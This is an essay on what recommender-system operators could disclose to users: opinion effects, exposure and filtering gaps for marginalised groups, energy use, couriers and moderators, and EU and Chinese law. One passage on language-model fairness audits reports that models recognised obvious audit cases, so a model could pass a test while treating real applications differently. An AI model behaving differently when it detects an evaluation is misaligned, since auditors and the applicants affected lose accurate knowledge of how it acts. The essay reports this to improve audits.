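Averages can hide large differences between people. On X in 2023, the shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. The sample was too small to confirm this difference, but if it is real, a Democrat who read the model notice could overestimate the effect on people like them.

An operator can compare what a person saw with what another ranking would have shown them, but nobody can measure how the feed changed that person's opinions, because that would require knowing what they would have thought without it. For Democrats in the 2023 study, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in the For You feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. X could calculate these shares for each user and show them on a settings page, beside the average effect on opinions. TikTok could similarly show how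 often a topic was repeated. A panel might read, with invented figures, "Last week, 140 of your 600 videos were about dieting. If we had ignored viewing time, it would have been about 60."

These panels would depend on software that labels posts by topic, politics or tone, and the labels can be wrong. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" from their experiment because it mostly measured comment length. Operators should check their labels against human judgments and publish the error rate with the figures. They should also let users turn the panel off, since someone with an eating disorder may not want a weekly count of dieting videos.

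### Who chooses the measure

The most serious objection is that platforms would choose measures that make them look good. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, for example, alternative rankings had significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes planned in advance: polarisation, time spent and users' experiences. A platform that adopted one of these rankings could advertise the fall in polarisation and leave out the worse experiences. It could also truthfully say that people had become warmer towards the other party, without adding that they had become cooler towards their own.

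Registering the plan before the test would limit this. The operator would publish the outcomes, the comparison feed and the length of the test, then report the result for every outcome. Plans may still have to change. Stray and colleagues had to replace one of their measures of engagement because a software fault had spoiled the data, and they listed this with their other departures from the plan. Users don't need such a list in the notice itself, but a link to it would let others check whether the operator had changed its measures after seeing the results.

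Outsiders can also run their own tests with browser extensions, but Stray and colleagues could not use them to change feeds in mobile apps, where most people use social media. A platform can also alter its ranking during a study without telling the researchers. Independent tests can show whether an operator's figures are plausible, but the operator can run larger tests and knows which version of the ranking each person saw.

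It would therefore be better for a regulator or an independent panel to choose the comparison feeds and a few outcomes that every large platform has to report. At least two comparison feeds seem necessary. One is a chronological feed, because users can understand it and many can switch to it. The other is the least harmful alternative the operator has tested. If the operator doesn't want to use that alternative, perhaps because people enjoyed it less, it could explain this in the notice.

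## Reporting effects on marginalised groups

Averages over all users can hide harm to a small group. Suppose an adult-content filter wrongly hides 3% of one group's harmless posts and 1% of everyone else's. If the group writes a tenth of all harmless posts, the operator could truthfully report that the filter wrongly hides 1.2% of harmless posts, without revealing that the group's are three times as likely to be hidden.

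A recommender can also harm a group by giving its members' items less exposure, or by giving its members worse recommendations. Each harm needs its own measure, because a system can cause one without the others.

| Harm | Example | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| Less exposure | A job site lists women below equally good men | The group's share of exposure minus its share of relevance |
| Worse recommendations | A music service predicts older listeners' tastes badly | The gap between groups in how many recommendations people say were worth their time |
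| Wrongful filtering | A filter mistakes posts about disability for graphic content | The gap between groups in the percentage of harmless posts that the filter hides |

The exposure measure comes from *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), which describes a shared test for ranking methods. Its organisers also combine the figures for all groups into one number, but acknowledge that this loses detail about which groups get too much or too little exposure. An operator should therefore publish a figure for each group.

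Outsiders can't easily measure whether a group gets worse recommendations, because they would need to know what many people received and what those people thought of it. Operators can ask their users. Clicks are a poor substitute for asking, since people may click on whatever is there when they have nothing better to choose from.

### How a small gap in score becomes a large gap in attention

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of a site that shows six software engineers to employers. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would consider that person suitable. Attention falls steeply down the list, and researchers commonly assume that the applicant in position j gets exposure of 1/log₂(1 + j).

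| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower than the men's, but their average exposure is 45% lower (0.39 compared with 0.71). Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, which is closer to the 29-point difference between the men's and women's shares of exposure. The women have 49.0% of the relevance and 35.5% of the exposure, so the measure in the first table is −13.5 percentage points.

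The site could close this gap by showing the men first to half of the employers and the women first to the other half, which would give both groups equal exposure. The rankings would be only slightly less useful to employers. The sum of each applicant's relevance multiplied by their exposure would fall by just 0.6%, and the site could report that figure as the trade-off for equal exposure.

A site could also reasonably aim to make exposure proportional to relevance instead of equal. The women would then get 49% of the exposure instead of 50%, but the difference would be much larger in a list where relevance varied more. Singh and Joachims argue that no single definition of fairness suits every ranking, so a site that calls its ranking "fair" should also say which definition it uses.

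The relevance scores may themselves be unfair. Singh and Joachims note that the 0.03 gap in relevance could exist because 3% of employers are biased against women. A site that gave exposure in proportion to relevance would pass on that bias and still report no gap between exposure and relevance. Users therefore need to know whether "relevance" measures an applicant's skills or how employers have reacted to similar people.

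### What audits have found

Some of the best-known early cases involved filters and moderation rules. In 2017 YouTube apologised after Restricted Mode, its optional filter for sensitive content, hid videos by LGBTQ creators. In 2019 TikTok acknowledged that it had limited the reach of videos by disabled people and said it had done so to protect them from bullying.

Exposure gaps can be hard to summarise in a single average. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) describes a 2016 study of Twitter in which the link between perceived gender and visibility changed with popularity. Users perceived as female were at a disadvantage among the most visible accounts, which an average for all women could have missed. The study counted followers, list memberships and retweets, which depend on people's choices as well as on any algorithm.

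Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, isolated the algorithm's effect by simulating networks with a majority and a minority and repeatedly applying five algorithms that suggest new connections. The suggestions could make the minority less visible, especially when members of each group tended to connect with the other. The effect depended on the network's structure, so an operator would have to test its own network.

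*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026), an audit of Bluesky feeds, suggests how a group could lose exposure even if the ranking uses no information about identity. Wang and Singhal collected the top 50 posts from 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes and looked for posts with identical text by different authors. They found 64,853 sets of such posts, closely matched by post age, across 250 feeds. In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not.

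An author's history on the feed seemed to matter most. When two authors posted duplicates and the feed had listed only one of them before, the newcomer's copy ranked higher 16% of the time. Even when newcomers had more followers, their copies ranked lower 74% of the time. Wang and Singhal did not compare demographic groups, and most of the duplicates were headlines, fan hashtags and greetings. But the same pattern could keep out members of a group that a feed has rarely listed before.

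Some systems now use language models to judge or rank content. Bekavac and Mayer warn that Grok's labels on X could systematically disadvantage some speakers, and that X's release gives auditors no way to check. Laboratory tests show that the choice of ranking method can greatly change how much exposure a group receives. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) tested ways of selecting documents for a language model to use in its answers. Women received 12.5% of the exposure under a standard ranking, 9.4% when randomness was added, and 52.3% under a method that tracked each group's exposure as it built the list.

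Tests of the models' own judgments are harder to interpret. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) summarises a study in which language models ranked whole lists and compared pairs of items, and which found subtle biases in favour of certain protected groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, re-examined a more striking claim about charitable aid, that models favour minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalise some of them when ranking requests side by side. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The advantage in ratings remained, at about half the published size. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one, but they could not do so for lending or medical triage.

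Vohra and Ravikiran found that the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always identified an obvious audit, and whenever two applications differed only in a detail such as race or a hobby, they rated them equally. An operator could therefore pass such a test with a model that behaves differently on real applications. The operator should report whether it tested real or invented cases and whether it varied their order.

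### What users said about fairness goals

An operator that corrects an exposure gap should tell its users, because the correction changes what they see. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) held face-to-face interviews with 30 students at a large US state university to ask what they would want to know. The 18 women and 12 men were between 18 and 32, and half were studying computing or a related subject. Each received $10.

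The first half of the interview covered how participants thought recommenders worked and what fairness meant to them. The second half was about Kiva, a nonprofit site where people lend money to borrowers who can't get ordinary credit. Participants considered how Kiva should explain a recommender that gave more prominence to borrowers it would otherwise rarely show.

Many participants had a reasonable idea of how personalisation works, but very few had thought about fairness to the people who supply the items. After a short discussion, many said it mattered to them, though most still weren't sure how it would change their own recommendations. Most wanted companies to describe their fairness goals, either in a short explanation or on a separate page. Some worried about manipulation. One called fairness-aware recommendation manipulative "in some sort of way" and suggested that the site say it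 had changed the list, then show the whole list without highlighting any item. Several wanted to choose between fairness and personalisation themselves.

They disagreed about where explanations should go. Several preferred a single explanation for the whole site, which would have room for details such as why borrowers in a particular region get little funding. Another option was a short, simple explanation on each recommended item.

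Sonboli and colleagues derived three requirements from these answers. An explanation should define the system's fairness goal, give the motive for adopting it, and not nudge users towards a decision, even for the sake of fairness.

The evidence is thin. The participants were young volunteers, and Sonboli and colleagues acknowledge that some may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, especially about a charity. People might care less about fairness on a food delivery app. The study also didn't test finished explanations, so it doesn't show whether they would help.

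Stating a motive without nudging is also difficult in practice. "Your loan could transform a forgotten community" gives a motive, but it also puts pressure on the lender. A more neutral notice for a lending site might read:

> Borrowers in some regions wait longer for loans, partly because few lenders see their requests. We keep two of the first ten places for these requests, which may match your past choices less closely than the loans they replace. You can turn this off in settings.

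### What X's label reports leave out

People need different information when a filter has hidden their posts. X's Under the Hood tool began in August as a pilot for a group of eligible accounts that Hutchinson describes as randomised. At first, it showed authors only monthly totals for each label. According to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026), the labels in X's code cover spam, violence, impersonation, hateful content and several kinds of adult content.

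Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker* (2026) reproduces the checker's report for July on one author's account. X had labelled 2 of the author's 383 posts, or 0.52%, as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who didn't follow the account. The report did not identify the two posts, so the author couldn't judge whether X had made a mistake.

X partly fixed this on 30 October. The tool now lists the posts that received a label, but only if fewer than 5% of the account's posts that month received it (popculturenews, *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned*, 2026). The author with 383 posts could see up to 19 posts for each label. Somebody with 20 posts could not see any, because one labelled post is already 5%. If a filter regularly misreads the way a group writes, the members it affects most are the least likely to see which of their posts were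 labelled.

An individual report also can't show how a group is treated. A disabled author who learns that X labelled 4% of her posts can't tell whether that is unusual, whether other disabled authors have the same problem, or whether the labels were correct. A campaign group could collect reports from volunteers, but authors who suspect suppression would be more likely to take part, and the 5% rule would withhold the posts of those with the most labels.

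Some demotions may not be labelled. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled*, an individual's reading of the August code, describes a check that exempts government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score from a label for spam replies. The system can still give their replies a ranking score of zero, though only X knows how often it does. A comparison based on labels could therefore make these accounts look better treated than they are.

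### Guessing who belongs to a group

X could compare groups itself only if it knew which users belonged to them. Most people never tell a platform their ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, so X would have to ask them or guess. Guessing creates a sensitive record that could also be used to discriminate.

X's code already contains two labels of this kind. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release can label each post's political inclination, for example as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking", and nothing in the release uses it to filter or rank posts. The system can also log how many posts of each kind it showed a viewer, along with the viewer's user ID, but this logging is off by default. The code does not show whether X has switched it on, how the model defines "left" and "right", or whether unreleased systems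 use the counts.

The other label is a guess at the viewer's gender. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras describes a step in the separate 2026 repository that attaches this guess, with a confidence score, to the request for a feed. The step doesn't always run. When it does, it can make a new guess for a new account but uses only a saved guess for an older one. The code doesn't show what X does with the guess after that, so we can't conclude that X ranks posts differently for men and women.

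Twitter's 2023 code had labels for Democrats, Republicans, "power users" and Elon Musk, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. An operator might use such labels to check whether a change to the ranking hurts one group, or to target that group. Users who know only that a label exists can't tell how it is used, so the operator should tell them what it infers about them, what it uses the inference for, and how often the inference is wrong.

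Wrong guesses can also hide the harm that the operator is trying to measure. In the example at the start of this section, the filter wrongly hid 3% of one group's harmless posts and 1% of everyone else's. Suppose software identifies 80% of the group's members but also assigns 10% of other people to the group. Because the group is small, more than half of the people assigned to it don't belong to it. The operator would measure error rates of about 1.9% for the group and 1.0% for everyone else, so the gap would look less than half its real size.

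### Asking people and testing from outside

Asking people which group they belong to is usually better than guessing, and an operator needs to ask only a sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 3% and 1%, it would need to check roughly 800 harmless posts from each group, or somewhat more if many came from the same authors. It could keep the answers out of its ranking and advertising systems, which would make it easier to comply with data protection rules.

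The main problem with asking users which groups they belong to is that those with most to fear from disclosure are probably the least likely to answer. An operator shouldn't ask about sexual orientation in a country where the answer could put someone in danger. Publishing only totals protects the people who do answer, but very small groups have to be left out or merged with others. Combining several months of data would let the operator report on some of these groups separately.

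Outside tests can avoid collecting personal data. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out identical applications under different names, so they know which group each invented applicant appears to belong to. Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest that language models may recognise such tests. Wang and Singhal's method avoids this problem because real users wrote the duplicate posts for their own reasons. But to compare groups, researchers would still need to know which group each user belongs to, and they might be able to include only users who state their identity publicly.

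The most practical approach seems to be for operators to measure gaps with voluntary answers and for outsiders to test whether the results are plausible. With invented figures, a notice about the adult-content filter could read:

> In October we asked a random sample of users whether they are LGBTQ, and 38% chose to answer. Reviewers then checked 900 harmless posts by people who said yes and 900 by people who said no. Our adult-content filter had wrongly hidden 27 of the first group's posts and 9 of the second group's. The results may differ for people who didn't answer. We did not use the answers for ranking or advertising, and we deleted them on 1 December.

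Deleting the answers protects the people who gave them, but it prevents anyone from repeating the calculation. An independent auditor should therefore check the figures before the operator deletes the answers.

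## Reporting energy use and effects on workers

A ranking also has effects that users can't see in the feed. Computers use electricity each time they produce a list, and many people's work depends on the ranking, including the couriers dispatched as a result of it and the moderators who check the content shown.

### Where a recommender uses energy

An operator uses energy to train its models and to serve each request, which means scoring and ordering items when somebody opens the app. The ranking also affects how much energy other people use. A feed that keeps people watching video for longer increases data traffic and the time their phones are on. Operators should report the energy used for training, for serving and by other people separately, because a change that reduces one can increase another.

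Most measurements of energy use come from a small research field called green recommender systems. In *Green Recommender Systems*, Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025) plugged their computers into smart power meters and ran 23 recommendation models on public datasets. Training a model used 0.41 kWh on average, while predicting a list of recommendations for each user in the dataset used 0.04 kWh.

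Training's share of a recommender's energy use depends on how many lists the service makes before it trains the model again. Training may account for about nine-tenths of the energy in a research experiment that makes only one list per user, but people can open a feed dozens of times a day. If a service made 50 new lists for every user before retraining, making those lists would use 2 kWh, about five times as much as training.

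The number of lists also affects which model uses less energy. MacridVAE, a deep-learning model, used 1.75 kWh for training and 0.04 kWh for each round of predictions. An older method called SVD used almost no energy for training but 0.28 kWh per round, so by the eighth round it would have used more in total than MacridVAE.

These figures don't transfer directly to a large platform, which has far more users and different hardware. *From Clicks to Carbon* (2024), an earlier version of this research, concluded that nobody could accurately estimate the global carbon footprint of recommender systems without further work. Wegmeth and colleagues repeated this conclusion a year later. Operators could supply much of the missing data from their own electricity meters.

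### Accuracy gained for energy spent

Researchers have also measured how much accuracy recommender systems gain by using more energy. *Ensembles at Any Cost?* (Nitschke, Wegmeth and Beel, 2026) reports 93 experiments, many of them on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. *Balancing carbon footprint and algorithm performance in recommender systems* (Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues, 2026) reports the emissions from tuning, which means training a model repeatedly with different settings to find the best ones. *Comparing data reduction strategies for energy-efficient green recommender systems* (Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of training models on less data.

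| Change | Effect on accuracy | Effect on energy or emissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the best few models to predict film ratings | Error falls by 0.96% | Energy rises by 19% | Nitschke and colleagues |
| Averaging several models to rank films | Ranking score rises by 5.7% | Energy rises by 103% | Nitschke and colleagues |
| Combining the best few models to predict anime ratings | Error falls by 1.2% | Energy rises by 2,005% | Nitschke and colleagues |
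| Tuning a deep-learning model for news | Recall rises from 0.62 to 0.72 | Emissions rise from 5.9 g to about 7 kg | Spillo and colleagues, 2026 |
| Training a book recommender on less data | Accuracy falls by 3.7% | Emissions fall by 43% | Spillo and colleagues, 2025 |

The percentages can make small differences in energy use look large. The anime ensemble used 21 times as much energy as the best single model, but the difference was only 0.2 watt-hours (Wh) because the single model needed just 0.01 Wh. Tuning can also be worthwhile for a platform even when it isn't for a researcher. The 7 kg of emissions correspond to roughly 15 kWh of electricity, and a platform that used this much once could apply the better settings for millions of people. An ensemble uses extra energy on every request because the platform has to run several models each time.

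None of these experiments shows that a simple model would do as well on a large platform. Nitschke and colleagues used small datasets and no deep-learning models. Wegmeth and colleagues found that deep-learning models used eight times as much energy as traditional ones without being more accurate, but they ran the models with default settings, and tuning might have changed the result. Still, the findings are a good reason for users and regulators to ask whether an operator tested a simpler model. An operator could answer (the figures here are invented), "Our current model uses 30% more electricity than the simpler one we tested, and people rate 2% more of its recommendations as worth their time."

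### How the denominator changes the conclusion

A rough calculation, using assumed figures rather than company data, shows how much the choice of unit matters. If a feed scores 1,500 candidate posts each time it loads, and the model needs 2 billion arithmetic operations per post, each load takes 3 trillion operations. Hardware that performs 300 billion operations per joule would use 10 joules per load. A user who loads the feed 50 times a day would account for 500 joules (0.14 Wh) a day, and 500 million such users would account for 69 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day.

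| Unit | Electricity for ranking |
|---|---|
| One feed load | 10 joules |
| One user for a day | 0.14 Wh |
| One user for a year | 51 Wh |
| All users for a day | 69 MWh |
| All users for a year | 25,000 MWh |

The company could truthfully tell users that ranking one person's feed for a year takes as much electricity as running a 10-watt light bulb for five hours. A critic could also truthfully say that ranking all users' feeds takes as much electricity as 7,000 homes, if each home uses 3,500 kWh a year. The per-user figure helps a user see whether opening the app less often would save much energy. The total is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to build a more efficient model. An ensemble that raised energy use by 19% would add only about 0.03 Wh a day per user but 13 MWh a day across the service.

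Energy use per load can fall while the total rises. If engineers halved the energy per load and people then loaded the feed 120 times a day instead of 50, the total would rise by 20%. An operator should therefore publish total energy use and energy use per user together, for the same period.

An energy report also needs to specify what its figures include. The calculation above covers only the arithmetic and leaves out training, gathering candidates, cooling and idle servers. If the hardware performed only 30 billion useful operations per joule, every number in the table would be ten times larger. Researchers also differ in what they include. Wegmeth and colleagues measured whole computers, while Spillo and colleagues used software that tracked a single process.

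Operators should report electricity use and carbon emissions separately. Wegmeth and colleagues used 45 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh for Sweden and 535 for Asia, so an operator could cut its reported emissions by more than 90% by moving its servers from Asia to Sweden, without saving any electricity. Emissions estimates also need a range. In their best-known result, Wegmeth and colleagues estimated the emissions behind one deep-learning research paper at 2.9 tonnes. They multiplied the energy for one clean run of the experiments by 40 to allow for failed and repeated runs. The 40 was the median guess of the people they interviewed, whose answers ran from 5 to 300, which would give estimates from 0.4 to 22 tonnes.

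### Traffic, devices and purchases

A ranking may cause other people to use more energy than the operator does. If a phone draws 1.5 watts, ten extra minutes a day use 0.25 Wh, nearly twice the daily ranking energy in the example. An operator can measure the extra minutes with a comparison feed. In the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, the alternative rankings changed daily use of Facebook and X by less than half a minute each, or about 0.01 Wh on such a phone. A comparison with a feed that doesn't autoplay videos might show a much larger difference.

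Network energy is harder to attribute. *GreenPassport* (2026), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of single AI requests, notes that network studies relate energy to the volume of traffic, its path, how heavily the network is used and where researchers draw the boundary. An operator could count a share of the network's total energy in proportion to the operator's share of traffic. It could also estimate how much less energy the network would use if people watched less video, which would often give a smaller figure because the equipment stays on either way. Both figures can be correct, so the operator should say which it is reporting.

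An online shop's products probably add more to its carbon footprint than the computers that rank them. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) describes a method that reorders recommendations by carbon footprint, with one setting to control how much relevance the shop gives up. In tests with three models and three product categories, the method could often cut the footprint of the recommended items substantially before quality dropped sharply. The size of the possible cut depended heavily on the model and the category. Most products had no published footprint, so the method estimated it, and a shop that uses the method should label these figures as estimates. It also shouldn't claim that customers' purchases became greener unless it has measured what they bought.

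### How fast delivery becomes pressure on a courier

Some recommenders rank people or their work. A delivery app chooses which courier to offer an order, a freelance site decides whose profile clients see first, and a music service ranks musicians' songs. A goal that the company sets for its customers' benefit can therefore affect these workers' income and safety.

Suppose a delivery app promises customers that food will arrive quickly and sets the deadline for each route at the average of the previous month's times. Half the trips on one route take 18 minutes and half take 22, so the deadline is 20. The slower couriers hurry to make it in 20, which brings the average down to 19. That becomes the next deadline, and the same couriers have to hurry again. The deadline keeps falling towards 18 minutes, the time of the fastest couriers. Nobody at the company decided that couriers should ride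 faster, and customers see only that deliveries are getting quicker.

The pressure on couriers depends on what happens when they fall behind. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* reports that companies track how quickly workers accept a job, how long the job takes and how customers rate it. Workers who decline jobs or get bad reviews may then get few or no offers, often without explanation. An earlier Human Rights Watch report on seven apps, including Uber and DoorDash, found that such measures often affect both how many offers a worker gets and how profitable they are.

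Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) bring together some of the evidence in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Drivers in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. In its survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, later cleared their names. In a separate survey in Paris and Bordeaux, about 1,000 workers reported earning under €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the French minimum wage.

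Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger protection, and people with complaints may be more willing to answer such surveys. The figures also can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of low pay rates or self-employed status. A company could isolate the algorithm's effect by adding five minutes to every deadline in some randomly chosen districts, then comparing accidents, earnings and refused jobs there with those in the other districts.

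A court in Bologna had clearer evidence about Deliveroo's system. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, it ruled in 2020 that the company had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. Customers who knew only that the app favoured "reliable" riders would not have known that illness and strikes counted against them.

A recommender system can also affect people it doesn't rank. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, give the example of songwriters, who earn royalties when a streaming service recommends somebody else's recording of their song. They observe that platforms are often reluctant to discuss such interests publicly. They found one exception, a page where Spotify says the cost of content may influence its recommendations.

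### Moderators and data labellers

Ranking also depends on data labellers, who mark examples used to train models to recognise spam or violence, and on moderators, who review posts that filters or users have flagged. The work can be harmful. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by US moderators who said it had damaged their mental health.

An operator's settings affect the amount of this work. If a service receives 10 million posts a day and its filter flags 1% of them for review, moderators get 100,000 posts. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes more than 800 hours a day, and flagging 2% would double that. Human review may reduce the number of harmless posts that the filter wrongly hides, including those of marginalised groups, but it also means more people spend their working day looking at violent or sexual images. Users who read only that "a person checks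 every removal" would learn about the benefit but not about moderators' exposure to these images.

An operator could report how many people moderate its content, how many hours of graphic material each of them sees and what they earn compared with local wages. The figures need to include contractors, because a company that outsources all its moderation could otherwise report that none of its employees sees graphic material.

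### What the law gives workers

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives these workers more information than customers get. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can ask a person to review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions.

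Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, while a few, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions fear that some governments will use the process to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). For now, an app that operates across the EU can't accurately describe its workers' rights in one sentence that applies to every country.

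In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) discuss German food delivery, where a courier may work for a subcontractor instead of the platform whose app assigns the orders. They support banning such subcontracting, and Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has also suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. A platform that uses subcontractors could truthfully tell customers that "all our couriers have employment contracts" without employing the couriers itself or taking responsibility for how its deadlines affect them.

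China regulates the dispatch algorithm more directly. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require companies that dispatch workers to protect their pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and penalties. Under guidance issued in 2021, food delivery platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers and should relax delivery deadlines where appropriate. The guidance addresses the falling deadline in the earlier example, which a right to an explanation would not stop.

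Labellers may gain more from a new international treaty. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted the first global standard for platform work. It applies to workers regardless of their employment status, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* notes that it covers online freelancing and data work as well as driving and delivery. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it may not cover moderators with ordinary jobs at outsourcing firms.

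### Whether customers should be told

The main argument for telling customers about effects on workers is that customers help cause those effects. They choose fast delivery and give the ratings that affect the jobs a courier is offered next. A customer who gives two stars because the soup was cold may not realise that the courier could lose work over it. Customers can use this information immediately, and they can't get it from a company's annual report.

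The argument against reporting these effects is that customers can do little about most of them and can't check what a company tells them. A notice could also shift responsibility onto customers, as if unsafe deadlines became acceptable once enough people had read about them and ordered anyway. Simet and Bacciarelli argue that workers shouldn't have to win their rights one lawsuit at a time. Customers' sympathy would be an even less dependable way to secure those rights. Long notices about energy and labour could also crowd out information about the ranking itself.

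Evidence from product labels suggests that such information can affect choices, within limits. In an experiment at a large US grocery chain, the political scientist Jens Hainmueller and two colleagues found that sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a generic one. But when the price of the cheaper labelled coffee rose by 9%, its sales fell by 30%.

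Labels also work under conditions that a feed usually lacks. Someone buying a fridge can compare energy ratings from a standard test, and will pay for the electricity. Coffee drinkers can choose a labelled bag instead of an unlabelled one. A social media user has no standard test to rely on, doesn't pay the data centre's electricity bill and may have no similar service to switch to.

Energy totals therefore seem to belong in company reports, where auditors and regulators can compare them, with a link for users who are interested. Users should get a notice in the app when they can act on it, for example by turning off automatic video. Working conditions need legal minimums whether or not customers know about them, but a delivery app should still explain how a customer's own choices affect the courier. With invented figures, it could write the following beside the delivery options:

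> We offer each order to the courier we expect to deliver it soonest. Couriers who are often late get fewer offers. Standard delivery takes about eight minutes longer than fast delivery, and we give the courier all of that time. A rating below four stars can reduce a courier's offers for two weeks, so please rate the restaurant separately if the problem was the food.

The claim about the eight minutes most needs an outside check, because the app could use that time to give the courier a second order, leaving the courier under as much pressure as before.

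## What the law requires platforms to tell users

Few laws require platforms to publish notices as detailed as those suggested so far. EU law mostly requires platforms to describe how they rank items. China also requires them to state the ranking's purpose publicly. Some US states have also passed disclosure laws, which companies oppose as forced speech.

### Article 27: main parameters and the reasons for them

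Article 27 of the DSA applies to online platforms, which store what users upload and show it to the public. Small firms are exempt. Platforms must state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. This description must include at least the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

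The law firm Freshfields points out that platforms don't have to list every parameter. The article doesn't mention weights, so X probably went further than it had to when it published its table in August.

Article 27 doesn't mention the ranking objective either, but the word "reasons" may cover it. A platform could write that replies count for more than likes "because they are a stronger signal of interest", but almost any platform could write this. The real reason might be that people who get replies open the app more often, which the platform wants. A platform can hardly explain why one reaction counts for more than another without saying what it is trying to achieve, so a regulator could reasonably read the article as covering the goal. Verfassungsblog (2023) warned that the article's value would depend on its interpretation, and platforms have little reason to choose the more demanding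 reading themselves.

Even on that reading, users would not learn what the operator gave up, who made the decision or how the ranking affects other people. They would also have to find the description in the terms, which few people open. The article is stronger on controls. A platform that offers several rankings must let users switch between them directly from the part of the app where the ranked items appear.

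### A feed without profiling

Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Each of their recommender systems must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Users can switch between this option and the default feed, and may learn more about the default ranking that way than from reading the terms. The option without profiling also has a goal, though. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it replaced personalised videos with ones that were popular locally and worldwide.

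The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted final guidance on these options on 17 September 2026. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advises platforms to present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards the one based on profiling, and honour their choice. While the non-profiling option is on, the platform should not continue to collect and process personal data to profile the user.

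In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept returning people to one based on profiling.

The EDPB also thinks that showing someone particular content could sometimes count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, notably when it can have serious consequences for that person. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences for them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and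 that a complex formula would not have been enough. Few entertainment feeds are likely to involve such decisions, but a job site's ranking might. If it did, publishing a table of weights like X's would not satisfy the GDPR.

### Risk reports written for regulators

The DSA deals with effects on society separately. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOSE*, summarises the duties of very large services. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year under four headings:

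- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- civic discourse and elections
- gender-based violence, public health, minors and mental wellbeing

Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok concern these two duties.

The DSA's risk headings cover public discourse and, through the right to non-discrimination, marginalised groups, but do not mention energy use or couriers' working conditions. Platforms publish their assessments, sometimes with confidential parts removed, but write them for the Commission, auditors and researchers. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that transparency towards such oversight bodies is essential for understanding risks that only appear in aggregate. A platform that has already measured an effect for its regulator could also put the main figure on a settings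 page with almost no extra work, but the DSA does not require this.

### Rules for sellers and shoppers

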